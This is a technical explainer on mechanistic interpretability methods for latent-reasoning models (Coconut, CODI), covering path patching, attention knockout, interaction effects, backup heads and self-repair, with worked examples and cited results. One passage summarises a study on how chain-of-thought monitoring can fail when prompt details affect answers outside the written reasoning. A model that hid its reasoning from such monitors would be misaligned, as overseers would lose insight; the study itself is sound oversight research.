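2. Set up a run on the original sentence in which every head keeps its original output, except the sender, which gets its output from the random-name sentence.
3. Carry out this run, recomputing the MLPs and the normalisation.
4. Save the value that the receiver would take in this run.
5. Run the original sentence again with the saved value at the receiver, and let everything after it compute normally.

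Wang and colleagues measured the change in the gap between the model's scores for the two names, averaged over more than 200 pairs of sentences. They used this method to work backwards from the output. The heads with the strongest direct effect are in layers 9 and 10 and copy a name from earlier in the sentence. Wang and colleagues then took the queries of these heads as the receivers and found a group of earlier heads that steer them away from the repeated name, "John". The earlier heads influence the answer mainly by changing where the copying heads attend.

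Wang and colleagues freeze the other heads and recompute the MLPs, so a "direct" path here can pass through any number of MLPs but through no other head. In an ordinary transformer, freezing the heads also stops a change from spreading to other positions, because only attention moves information between positions.

In Coconut and CODI, information moves between positions through the fed-back vectors as well as through attention. With the original path patching method, a change in state 1 could still alter state 2, then state 3, and so on to the end, so the test would not isolate a direct link. Path patching between latent steps therefore has to freeze both the fed-back vectors and the attention outputs.

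### Giving each route its own copy of the input

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method from single links to any set of routes. They rewrite the computation so that each route has its own copy of the input. Take a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, that each add their output to a running total:

$$G(x) = f_1\big(f_0(x) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x$$

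The input appears four times on the right, once for each route through the network. Numbering these appearances gives

$$G_T(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

If all four copies are equal, the network behaves as usual. To test whether the second layer uses the first layer's output, one can replace $x_3$ alone with a different input. The network's output should stay the same if the second layer doesn't use the first layer's output.

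Each of the 16 possible routes from state 1 to state 6 would likewise get its own copy of state 1. Changing only the copy on the route 1 → 6 gives the direct effect, and changing the other 15 gives the mediated effect. In practice, we don't have to build all the copies, because freezing the right parts of a run has the same effect as changing the copy on a single route.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues don't expect the change in output to be exactly zero, which they consider too strict for modern networks. They compare it with the effect of replacing the input on every route:

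$$\text{Proportion explained} = \left(1 - \frac{\text{average effect of replacing the routes called unimportant}}{\text{average effect of replacing all routes}}\right) \times 100\%$$

The figure can fall below zero if the partial replacement disturbs the model more than the full one. In one experiment, they studied induction heads, which continue a repeated phrase by finding its earlier occurrence, in a two-layer model without MLPs. They proposed that the values these heads read come straight from the word's embedding, bypassing the first layer's heads. This hypothesis explained 64.1% of the effect. When they also allowed routes on which a first-layer head attends to the word's own position, the figure rose to 86.2%. The bypass was real, but an account with only the bypass left out a sizeable contribution from the first layer.

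The same scoring could test whether latent reasoning is a chain without testing each of the ten skip links separately. The experimenter would give each latent position its usual input vector but replace the keys and values at all earlier latent positions with those from another problem. For the answer tokens, the experimenter would replace the keys and values at every latent position except the last. If the model still gave its usual answers, the chain from one state to the next would be sufficient.

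### Why freezing the latent states is not enough

One way to try to hold steps 2 and 3 fixed is to save $h_2$ and $h_3$ from an ordinary run and feed them in again after changing $h_1$. This works for the link from state 1 to state 3, because the model produces state 3 at the second latent position and there is no other position in between. For longer links, the change to $h_1$ can still affect the result through the positions in between.

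State 4 comes out of the third latent position. After the change to $h_1$, the first position stores different keys and values. The second position still receives the old $h_2$, but its attention heads read these new keys and values and add the result to the residual stream. As a result, the keys and values that the second position stores also differ from the second layer up, and the third position can read them.

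For example, suppose a layer-1 head at the second position copies a number from the first, a layer-2 head at the third position copies it from the second, and no head at the third position attends to the first. If the number at the first position goes up by 1, it also goes up at the third, even with $h_2$ and $h_3$ frozen. An experimenter who froze only these two vectors might report that step 4 read step 1 directly, when the second position had passed the number along. The effect disappears if the second position's keys and values are also restored from the ordinary run.

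With latent states as the nodes, the passed-along number still counts as a skip. To show that the positions in between played no part either, the experimenter has to restore their keys and values in every layer. For the link from state 1 to state 6 the procedure is:

1. Run the model normally and save all six states and the key–value cache.
2. Put the changed $h_1$ in at the first latent position, run that position alone, and save its new keys and values.
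3. Assemble a cache with the original entries for the prompt, the new entries for the first latent position, and the original entries for positions 2 to 4.
4. Feed the original $h_5$ in at the fifth position. The vector that comes out is state 6 with only the direct link open.
5. Put this state 6 into an ordinary run with the original cache and see what happens to the answer.

The last stage is necessary because a vector may change in ways that nothing later uses. The procedure also takes little compute. Measuring the direct effect on the receiving state for all ten skip links requires 14 passes through a single position in addition to the ordinary run, one for each of the four possible sources and one for each link.

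Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, took the same precaution with written reasoning. They asked Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to diagnose thyroid patients and tested whether details such as the patient's sex affected the answer separately from the reasoning. They took reasoning that the model had written without the detail and found the point where its answer settled. They then added the detail to the prompt and recomputed only the answer, keeping both the text of the reasoning and the keys and values stored for it. If they had kept only the text, the model would have processed it again with the detail in view and stored different keys and values. The direct effect averaged about 7% of the total effect for the patient's sex and about 14% for a field recording a query about thyroxine, a thyroid hormone. These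 percentages are approximate, because the direct effect was measured on an answer forced midway through the reasoning and the total effect on the final answer, but they suggest that most of the influence ran through the reasoning.

There is evidence that the cache in latent models carries a great deal of information. In *SCIT*, Ding, Huang and Yang (2026) tested two six-step models built on GPT-2, one of them a CODI model, on short arithmetic stories. In one story, Alice has 7 red and 8 blue balls and gives away 2 red ones, so the answer is 13. In a matching story, she is left with 11 red balls. If the model added that 11 to the 8 blue balls from the first story, it would answer 19. Ding and colleagues copied parts of the model's run on the second story into its run on the first and checked whether 19 became the highest-scoring answer in a fixed set of candidates.

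When they copied the values that the latent steps had stored in the cache, either in all layers or in the last four, this happened at least 99.6% of the time. Copying only the keys, the current hidden vector, or the cache entry of a single position had much less effect. In models like these, freezing only the hidden vectors would leave the cached values, which are the main carrier of the information, free to change. Restoring the cache at a single intermediate position might not be enough either, because the relevant content seems to extend over several positions. But the full set of checks succeeded for only one CODI model. In several 8-billion-parameter models, the information went through the prompt's part of the cache instead.

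As of early October 2026, no published work appears to have measured the direct effect of one latent step on another. Bürger and colleagues measured a direct effect of the prompt on the answer that bypasses the written reasoning, and Ding and colleagues measured only effects on the answer. It is still unknown whether the long links in Li and colleagues' matrices are direct, although short runs could settle this.

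### Attention knockout

An experimenter can stop a later position from attending to an earlier one instead of changing what the earlier position contains. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) call this attention knockout in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They set the later position's attention score for the earlier position to minus infinity before each head in the chosen layers converts its scores into weights, so the earlier position gets a weight of zero.

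The experiment used prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should complete with "Apple". Blocking the final position from attending to the company's name in the middle to upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. Information about the relation ("is owned by") therefore reached the final position before information about the company did.

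To test the link from state 1 to state 6 with knockout, the experimenter blocks the fifth latent position, where the model computes state 6, from attending to the first position in every layer. Nothing else is fixed, so the other positions can still attend to the first and pass on its information, and the feedback still runs. Knockout therefore shows whether the model needs the direct link when all the other routes are open, while freezing shows whether the direct link can transmit a change when those routes are closed.

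Knockout and freezing can give different answers for the same link. If state 1's number reaches state 6 both directly and through state 3, knocking out the direct link may do no harm, but freezing will show that the link works. In the cancellation example, knockout would reveal the hidden link because, with $h_1 = 1$, removing it would change state 4 from $2 \times 4 - 8 = 0$ to 8.

Knocking out attention to a latent step increases the weight on every other position, because the weights must still add up to one. For example, a head that gave three positions weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 will give the last two 0.6 and 0.4 once the first is blocked. Some of the damage may come from this extra weight on the other positions. Knockout also cuts off everything stored at the blocked position, including information that attention had already brought there from the prompt, so an effect doesn't show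 that the latent state itself supplied the information.

The first latent position might be useful without holding anything about the specific problem, because a model may have learned to rely on having some vectors there, much as it can rely on a learned prompt that is the same for every input. *Reasoning or Just Prompting?* (2026), a paper on latent reasoning about molecules, therefore distinguishes removing access to the latent states from replacing their content. Replacing one molecule's latent states with another's is a better test of whether their specific content matters, especially if the answer shifts towards the other molecule.

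### Restoring or corrupting

Every patching experiment starts from one run and inserts activations from another source. Inserting the wrong content into the chosen link during a normal run shows whether the behaviour breaks. The experiment can also start from a run on an altered problem and insert the right content into the link, which shows whether the behaviour returns. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that these two tests are not symmetric.

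Suppose state 6 adds a number from state 1 to a number from state 3. Corrupting the link from state 1 makes the sum wrong, but restoring that link in a run where both numbers are wrong doesn't fix it, because the number from state 3 is still wrong. Now suppose instead that states 1 and 3 hold copies of the same number and state 6 can use either. Corrupting one link doesn't change the result, because state 6 can use the other copy, and restoring one link is enough to correct a run where both copies are wrong. An experimenter who only corrupts links or only restores them will therefore miss one of these arrangements.

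Aswal and colleagues corrupted the input to Coconut and CODI models on arithmetic problems and restored the models' latent positions. Restoring a single position recovered only a little, but restoring all of them together recovered more than any other set of positions they tried. A position that has little effect alone may therefore still matter, because it may need the others to work. Corrupting would be better for finding links that have to operate together, while restoring would be better for finding links that can replace each other.

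### What to put in the changed step

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues list several sources for the foreign content, including another input from the same dataset, an edited version of the original input, an average and zeros. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results in GPT-2, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on the average activation. When they removed heads, they instead used averages over the random-name sentences. One name always appears twice in the original sentences, so an average over those would have preserved that clue.

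For testing a link between latent steps, the most informative replacement values probably come from a problem with the same wording and one different number, like the pairs that Ding and colleagues used. The experimenter can then predict how state 6 should change if the link carries that number. Replacing the values with zeros shows only that something changed.

Even a well-matched source creates a conflict when the experimenter freezes the steps in between. State 1 now comes from a problem with 11 red balls, while the restored cache at the later positions comes from a problem with 5. No normal run contains this combination, so the model may not behave as it usually does. Ding and colleagues make a similar point about combining one run's keys with another run's values, and they treat such experiments as diagnostics rather than samples of the model's normal behaviour. Using problems that differ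 less reduces the conflict but makes a weak link harder to detect.

### Which layers to change

Changing $h_1$ alters the first latent position's keys and values in all layers, so the procedure above tests the link as a whole. To find where the link operates, the experimenter can insert the new keys and values in some layers and keep the original ones in the rest. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with coarse patches, moving to finer ones, and using path patching only once it is clear which components are worth connecting.

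Blocking a single layer may change little if neighbouring layers read the same information, which is a reason to work with a window of several layers. Geva and colleagues blocked nine layers at a time in a 48-layer GPT-2 and five in a 28-layer model. A wide window is more likely to catch the link but locates it less precisely. Ding and colleagues narrowed down the location by testing windows of different sizes. Copying the values in layers 8 and 9 alone moved the answer in 87.5% to 99.2% of cases, nearly as often as copying them in all twelve layers.

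Changing keys and values separately can also be useful. Replacing only the values changes what a head receives from the first latent position but not how much it attends to that position, at least in the first layer that reads it. Replacing only the keys changes how much attention the position gets. If state 6 changes only when the keys are replaced, the content of state 1 has influenced where the model attended, and the information that reached state 6 may have come from another position.

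## Why direct and mediated effects do not add up

In a transformer, the gap between the total effect of a change and the sum of its direct and mediated effects can be larger than either effect. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) explains where this gap comes from and shows that the most common patching score includes it.

An attention head adds its output to the residual stream, which also carries what earlier layers and the other heads in its layer added. Everything in the stream except the head's output is the head's bypass, because it reaches later layers without passing through the head. Later layers receive only the sum of the two and process it nonlinearly, so the effect of the head's output can depend on what the bypass carries. Every component in a transformer has a bypass, because every layer adds to the stream.

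### Four runs and four effects

The runs use two inputs, one clean and one corrupted, such as the sentence about Mary and John and a copy with three unrelated names. The component and its bypass can each take their value from either input, which makes four possible runs. The output of a run is $Y_{mb}$, where $m$ is 1 if the component has its clean value and 0 if it has its corrupted value, and $b$ is defined the same way for the bypass.

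| Output | Component | Bypass | How to produce the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| $Y_{11}$ | clean | clean | Run the clean input |
| $Y_{10}$ | clean | corrupted | Run the corrupted input and insert the component's clean value |
| $Y_{01}$ | corrupted | clean | Run the clean input and insert the component's corrupted value |
| $Y_{00}$ | corrupted | corrupted | Run the corrupted input |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues define four effects from these runs:

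$$\text{Natural indirect effect (NIE)} = Y_{11} - Y_{01}$$

$$\text{Pure indirect effect (PIE)} = Y_{10} - Y_{00}$$

$$\text{Pure direct effect (PDE)} = Y_{01} - Y_{00}$$

$$\text{Interaction (INT)} = Y_{11} - Y_{10} - Y_{01} + Y_{00}$$

The NIE is the loss from corrupting the component in an otherwise clean run. The PIE is the gain from restoring it in an otherwise corrupted run, and the PDE is the gain from restoring everything except the component. The interaction term is what remains of the total effect after subtracting the two pure effects:

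$$\text{Total effect} = Y_{11} - Y_{00} = \text{PIE} + \text{PDE} + \text{INT}$$

$$\text{NIE} = \text{PIE} + \text{INT}$$

Researchers usually measure a component's importance by corrupting it, which gives the natural indirect effect (NIE). The NIE includes the whole interaction term, so they attribute all of that term to the component, even though it depends on both the component and its bypass.

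### Either suffices, or both are required

Suppose the output is 1 when the model gets the answer right and 0 when it doesn't. If a clean value in either the component or the bypass is enough for the right answer, the output is the maximum of $m$ and $b$. If both must be clean, the output is the minimum. In the last row of the table, each contributes half.

| Arrangement | NIE | PIE | PDE | INT | Total |
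|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either suffices (maximum) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Both required (minimum) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Each contributes half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Corrupting and restoring each miss a component that the other finds, as the zeros in the NIE and PIE columns show. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) therefore describes a procedure that corrupts and restores components and uses both results to tell the three arrangements apart.

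The direct and mediated effects between latent states, as defined earlier, each measure the loss from changing one set of routes in an ordinary run. With the states in between as the component and the skip link as the bypass, the mediated effect is $Y_{11} - Y_{01}$ and the direct effect is $Y_{11} - Y_{10}$. Their sum is the total effect plus the interaction term. When either route alone suffices, both effects are 0 although the total effect is 1. When the answer requires both routes, each effect is 1, so their sum is twice the total effect.

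The same caution applies to written reasoning. In Bürger and colleagues' diagnosis experiment, the direct effect of the patient's sex was about 7% of the total effect. The remaining 93% includes any interaction between the reasoning and the direct route, so it isn't purely an effect of the reasoning.

### How large the term is in real models

If the interaction were negligible, ranking heads by NIE and by PIE would give the same order. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. For the smallest GPT-2 on the Mary and John task, the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted sentence swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used three unrelated names.

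Agreement was worse in larger models. On the same task, it fell to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. On another task, in which the model completes a range of years with a later year, it fell from 0.513 in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.10 in GPT-2 XL. A researcher who kept only the highest-ranked heads in these larger models could get very different heads depending on which score they used.

The scores for individual heads show the problem. The figures below are for the smallest GPT-2 with three unrelated names, averaged over 1,000 pairs of sentences. They measure the gap between the two names' logits, the raw scores the model converts into probabilities. Small discrepancies in the sums are due to rounding.

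| Head | Role in the task | PIE | INT | NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 9, head 9 | Copies the right name | 2.58 | −2.28 | 0.29 |
| Layer 9, head 6 | Copies the right name | 1.09 | −1.56 | −0.47 |
| Layer 5, head 5 | Helps to detect the repeated name | 0.02 | 1.06 | 1.08 |
| Layer 8, head 6 | Steers the copying heads away from the repeated name | −0.02 | 1.24 | 1.21 |
| Layer 10, head 7 | Pushes against the right name | −1.61 | 0.37 | −1.25 |

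The first head has the highest PIE of all 144 heads but only the twelfth-highest NIE. The second also copies the right name, but corrupting it improves the result, so its NIE alone would make it look harmful. The PIE alone would make the layer-5 head look unimportant, because restoring it has almost no effect when the corrupted sentence contains no repeated name to detect, yet corrupting it in a clean run does a lot of damage. These are averages, and for 22 of the 26 heads in the known circuit, the PIE varied between sentences by more than the size of its mean.

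Groups of heads also interact. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues had identified as the circuit for this task, and the gap between the names fell by 4.75. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered the gap by only 3.68, and it lowered the gap less than replacing the 26 did on 860 of the 1,000 pairs.

The other 118 heads explain this result. Replacing them lowered the gap by 1.44 while the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 after the circuit was removed. The heads therefore helped the model when the circuit was intact and pushed it towards the wrong name when it was not, which testing only the intact model would have missed.

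### When the term is small

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction depends on how far the component moves between the two inputs, how far the bypass moves, and how curved the later computation is:

$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^{\top}\, \bar H\, \delta_B$$

Here $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$ are the changes in the component and the bypass, and $\bar H$ is the average curvature of the output between the four runs. The term is zero if either change is zero or if their effects are additive, as they are when the later computation is linear.

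Attention isn't linear, because it multiplies a weight by a value. Suppose a head gives an earlier position a weight of 0.9 in the clean run and 0.1 in the corrupted run, and the value there is 10 in the clean run and 2 in the corrupted run. The head then contributes 9 in the clean run and 0.2 in the corrupted run, so the total effect is 8.8. Restoring only the clean value in the corrupted run adds 0.8, and restoring only the clean weight adds 1.6. The remaining 6.4, nearly three-quarters of the total, comes from the interaction between weight and value.

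This could easily happen on a skip link. When a latent model computes state 6, state 5 enters at that position and helps form the query, while the cache supplies keys and values from the first latent position. The chain of states can therefore affect how strongly the model reads the skip link, which can supply the content. If so, part of the effect depends on both routes, and assigning that part to only one makes no sense.

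Using similar inputs reduces the problem. In the attention example, if the value rises only from 2 to 6 and the weight from 0.1 to 0.5, the interaction falls from 6.4 to 1.6. The effect also appears in real models. When the corrupted sentence only switched one word between singular and plural, the NIE and PIE rankings correlated at 0.996.

Comparing similar inputs can also miss components that matter. The sentence with swapped names still contains a repeated name, so the heads that detect repetition do nearly the same thing in both runs. With this corruption, none of the four induction heads in the circuit would rank in the top 26 by NIE, whereas the layer-5 head in the table ranked second when the corrupted sentence used three unrelated names. In latent reasoning, changing only one number in a word problem may likewise miss a link that carries information both problems share, such as which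 operation to perform.

The interaction is also mostly absent from transformers compiled with Tracr, which researchers use to test interpretability methods. Tracr turns a hand-written program into a transformer and gives each variable its own part of the residual stream. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction in 99 of 129 such programs. A method that works on these models may therefore fail on a trained one.

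The choice of readout can also create an interaction. Suppose that two routes each add 4 to the logit gap between the right answer and its only competitor. If the gap starts at 0, it rises to 4 with one route and 8 with both, so their effects on the gap add up. The probabilities of the right answer are 50%, 98.2% and 99.97%, which give an interaction of −0.46 and make the routes look redundant. If the gap starts at −8 instead, the probabilities are 0.03%, 1.8% and 50%, and the same routes seem to require each other.

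For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend logit differences, which more closely match how transformers add up contributions. The KL divergence in Li and colleagues' influence matrix would be a poor choice for measuring interactions.

### Backup heads and self-repair

Researchers found either-or redundancy early in work on language models. When Wang and colleagues removed all three main name-copying heads, the logit gap fell by only 5% because other heads now wrote the right name to the output. Wang and colleagues called the eight strongest of these "backup heads" and suggested that the cause might be dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network.

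Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that other layers compensated for the loss of an attention layer even in models trained without dropout. The compensation is usually incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda put it at about 70% of the lost contribution in *The Hydra Effect*, so removing the original component still had a visible effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports partial repair for many late heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of the model's training text.

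A loss can also be smaller than expected because some components stop working against the answer. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the repair on the name task to the two heads that suppress the right name. These heads respond to the name the model is about to produce, so they have less to suppress once the copying heads are gone. Backup heads use a different mechanism to increase their support for the right name.

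To find backup heads without knowing them in advance, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measure every head's effect in the intact model and again after removing a chosen primary set, then rank the heads by how much their effect grows. They prove that testing each head only in the intact model can fail to distinguish a fully dormant backup from an irrelevant head.

On the name task, removing the three copying heads lowered the logit gap only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The ranking put a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact model. When the ranking was based on removing other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, it did so only about 40% of the time, so the 94.1% wasn't just an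 effect of disturbing the model.

Gong and colleagues also checked that the heads they found did the repairing. After removing the copying heads, they froze the eight top-ranked heads at their original outputs, and the gap fell by a further 0.90. The evidence is weaker for other kinds of heads. The ranking agreed with measured repair in 11 of 12 further tests, but the average rank correlation was 0.12.

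Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensation isn't a response to damage. They studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether a statement is true. In each model they found one or two neurons that carried about half of the effect, and varied the signal in these neurons from its normal strength through zero to its reverse. A backup that switches on only when the signal is lost should stay flat at first and then rise.

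Instead, the contributions of later components changed nearly linearly with the strength of the signal. Of the 81 components that these neurons could affect, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those moved in the opposite direction to the signal. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the response at others with a typical error of 9% of its range. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the components were already counteracting the signal in the intact model, and that removing the signal ends this opposition.

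This account fits much of what Gong and colleagues saw, because their backup heads were already contributing before the removal and contributed more as more copying heads were removed. But it rests mainly on one task with a one-word answer, and Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose output words relate to truth or falsity. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates the repair in GPT-2 XL into parts. With ten heads removed, other heads and MLPs supplied 0.51 of the 0.97 logits of repair, not counting the release of copy-suppressing heads or a change in normalisation. The 0.51 is a net figure and could include other forms of released opposition.

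A head that does the same job as a removed head isn't necessarily its backup. Vaidyanathan and colleagues retested the four backup heads that most resemble the copying heads and found that three had almost the same effect whether or not the copying heads were present. Another of the eight backup heads went from hurting the task by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24 when the copying heads were removed. Detecting such changes requires a test with the copying heads removed.

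Nobody knows how much self-repair occurs in latent reasoning. Coconut and CODI models are trained specifically on particular tasks, which might increase self-repair. In a preliminary experiment, *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) found that repair for one copying head grew as GPT-2 was trained further on the name task.

### What to run for a skip link

A skip link can carry a number that the chain of latent states also carries. Changing the link alone then has no effect, just as if the link didn't exist. To tell the two cases apart, the experimenter has to change the skip link and the other routes separately and together. In the table, 1 means that state 6 still receives what it needs to produce the right number.

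| What supplies state 6 | Nothing changed | Skip link changed | Other routes changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the skip link | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Only the other routes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Either is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both are necessary | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To detect a redundant skip link, the experimenter compares the last two columns. Once the other routes have been changed, changing the skip link destroys the result. If the answer requires both the skip link and the other routes, this comparison shows no difference, and the experimenter has to compare the first two columns instead.

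Three of these runs use procedures already described: the ordinary run, the run that changes only the direct link, and the run that changes state 1 and recomputes everything after it. The fourth needs one more pass through the fifth latent position. For this pass, the experimenter keeps the original keys and values for the prompt and the first latent position, but takes the vector $h_5$ and the keys and values for positions 2 to 4 from the run with the changed state 1.

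It is worth comparing the four versions of state 6 before looking at the answer:

$$\text{INT}_{h_6} = h_6^{11} - h_6^{10} - h_6^{01} + h_6^{00}$$

In the superscripts, the first digit is 1 if the skip link is unchanged, and the second is 1 if the other routes are unchanged. The result is a vector that is zero if the effects of the routes add. Looking only at the answer can be misleading because the answer tokens may also read the number from another latent position, which would hide a real change in state 6.

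Redundancy also limits what we can conclude from a successful chain. If a model still answers correctly after an experimenter corrupts all its skip links, the chain is sufficient, but the skip links may be too. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with two identical circuits, either of which can produce the answer. An account that includes only one circuit matches the model's behaviour until someone removes that circuit and the model still answers correctly using the other. Similarly, if a model keeps its accuracy after losing its latent steps, those steps may still have been sufficient to produce the answer.

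A less detailed version of the test overwrites whole latent states two at a time. With six states, this takes 15 runs per problem in addition to the six single-state runs. If overwriting states 2 and 3 separately changes few answers but overwriting both changes many, either state can probably substitute for the other. If overwriting both does less damage than the sum of the two separate effects, the states may form a chain or supply two things that the model needs at once, and path patching is needed to tell these cases apart.

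Some redundancy involves more than two states, and there are 42 larger sets to test. The method of Gong and colleagues avoids testing each set separately, because the growth in one component's effect after removing a whole set includes its interactions with every combination inside that set. For a skip link, this means changing all the other routes at once and then testing the link. The result shows whether the link matters more without them, but not which of them had been masking its effect.

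The link's effect could grow because of a spare copy of the number or because the link normally works against the answer. Replacing the link's keys and values with those from a problem that differs in one number, as before, would help distinguish these explanations. Mixing the original and changed contents of the other routes in several proportions would then show whether the link's contribution changes gradually or only once those routes have lost most of their information.

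## Following known intermediate values through a latent reasoning model

Path patching can show that a link matters, but to learn what the link carries, an experimenter also has to know which values to look for. This is difficult with word problems because many have several correct solutions with different intermediate results. Liang and Pan instead trained CODI models on repeated multiplication and addition, where the inputs determine every intermediate value.

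### The task

Each problem is a row of numbers from 1 to 49. The solver starts with the first number, multiplies it by the next, adds 1, keeps the remainder after division by 50, and repeats this until the row ends:

$$s_1 = x_1, \qquad s_t = s_{t-1}\,x_t + 1 \pmod{50}$$

For the inputs 7, 3 and 4, this gives

$$s_2 = 7 \times 3 + 1 = 22, \qquad s_3 = 22 \times 4 + 1 = 89 \equiv 39 \pmod{50}$$

The answer is 39, and the bridge state is 22, an intermediate value that a solver following these steps has to compute first. A model could in principle avoid computing 22, because $7 \times 3 \times 4 + 4 + 1$ is also 89, so finding 22 inside the model is evidence about its method.

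Liang and Pan call this a two-hop problem. Their standard model is a GPT-2-style transformer with three layers and two attention heads per layer. The teacher's written solution lists the states. The student's sequence consists of the three numbers, an opening marker, six latent positions, a closing marker and the answer position.

### Four ways to look for 22

The logit lens applies the model's own output step to a vector from the middle of the network. If $h$ is the residual stream at some layer and position, the lens computes

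$$\tilde p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h) + b_U\big)$$

where LN is the model's final normalisation, and $W_U$ and $b_U$ normally turn the last layer's vector into token scores. A high probability for 22 means that the vector already points towards 22 as an output. At the six latent positions, the correct bridge state had an average probability of 0.36 to 0.71, far above the 0.02 of a random guess among 50 values. The lens can miss information that the model stores in some other form. It also doesn't show what the model uses, and *PatchLens* (2026) points out that later layers may overwrite even the top-ranked token.

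A linear probe is a small classifier trained on the model's vectors. Here it computes a weighted sum of a vector's 256 numbers for each of the 50 possible values. Liang and Pan trained separate probes for each position and depth, using only problems that the model had answered correctly, and tested them on held-out problems. The bridge state became readable at the opening marker after the second layer, and the probes were nearly always right at all six latent positions. A weighted sum can't easily multiply two numbers modulo 50, so the probe probably didn't work out 22 from traces of 7 and 3. But the probe may pick up information that the model never uses.

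Attention maps show how much weight each position gives to earlier ones. In several heads, the answer position put a large weight on the last number, which is 4 in the example. The map doesn't show what information the head moved from that position or whether the output depended on it.

Activation patching tests whether the model uses what it holds. Liang and Pan corrupted one input by doubling it modulo 50. Changing the 4 to 8 leaves the bridge state at 22 but moves the answer to 27, while changing the 3 to 6 moves the bridge state to 43 and the answer to 23. They then restored the original vector at one position and depth and measured how much of the lost accuracy came back:

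$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{\text{accuracy after patching} - \text{accuracy when corrupted}}{\text{accuracy when clean} - \text{accuracy when corrupted}}$$

Patching replaces the whole vector, so it can't show which part of the content caused the effect. The lens and the probes help narrow that down.

### The last number bypasses the latent steps

For the last number, Liang and Pan's patches recovered 0% at the latent positions and 100% at the answer position. Together, these results show that the last number reaches the answer without passing through the latent steps. The 100% alone would not show this, because the number could have reached the answer position through those steps.

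The last number may reach the answer position through the closing marker rather than directly. Probes couldn't decode it at the latent positions, but they decoded it almost perfectly at the closing marker and with a probability of about 0.85 at the answer position. Blocking the answer position's attention to the last number would test this, but Liang and Pan don't report doing so.

Another of their experiments nearly settles the question, though. They blocked the answer position from attending to both markers and to every latent position except the second, and accuracy was still 97% on problems that the intact model got right. The answer position must therefore have read the last number directly from the prompt, unless it got the number from the second latent position, where neither probing nor patching detected it. The direct route is therefore sufficient by itself, but the intact model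 may also use the closing marker.

### Why a step that holds 22 may not deliver it

The bridge state takes a different route. When Liang and Pan blocked the answer position from both markers and all six latent positions, accuracy fell to 3.8%, not much better than guessing. Reopening the positions one at a time showed which could supply the missing value.

They also swapped activations between problems that share the last number but have different bridge states. For example, 5, 2 and 4 give a bridge state of 11 and an answer of 45. If the model receives 7, 3 and 4 but answers 45 after the swap, it has used the bridge state from the first problem.

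| Position | Accuracy when it is the only one left open | Swaps that produce the other problem's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 4.9% | 90.1% |
| Latent position 1 | 87% | 80.1% |
| Latent position 2 | 97% | 71.5% |
| Latent position 3 | 94% | – |
| Latent position 4 | 80% | – |
| Latent position 5 | 47% | 0.5% |
| Latent position 6 | 28% | 0% |
| Closing marker | 4% | 0% |

Swaps at latent position 3 still affected about half of the problems. Patching gave similar results. After Liang and Pan corrupted the middle number, restoring the opening marker after the second layer recovered 100% of the accuracy. Restoring latent position 1 recovered about 80%, and restoring latent position 2 recovered about 70% in the earlier layers. Restoring later latent positions recovered nothing.

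The two columns seem to conflict. Latent position 5 can supply the bridge state in nearly half of the problems when it is the only source, yet overwriting it almost never changes the model's answer to the other problem's answer. This is probably because the model stores several copies of the value and mostly reads the early ones.

When the 3 in the problem is corrupted to 6, the latent positions hold 43 instead of 22. Restoring position 5 puts one correct copy, or two if position 6 copies it, next to four or more wrong ones. The answer position mixes what it reads according to its attention weights, which seem to be higher for the early positions, so it still gets something close to 43. In the knockout experiment, every copy is correct, so removing all but one leaves no wrong copies to mix with it, and the attention that would have gone to the removed copies has to go elsewhere.

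Restoring position 1 works because the model recomputes the later latent states, so a correct 22 at position 1 can pass through the feedback and replace the wrong copies at later positions. The recovery was about 80% across the layers, including after the last one, where the feedback is the only path to later positions. The opening marker is the extreme case. The value passes from it to the first latent state, so changing the marker changes everything after it, but the answer position can't get the value from the marker itself.

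This explanation is an inference from the separate results, and one experiment could test it. If the late copies fail to determine the output only because the early ones outweigh them, restoring latent positions 3 to 6 together should recover more than restoring any one of them.

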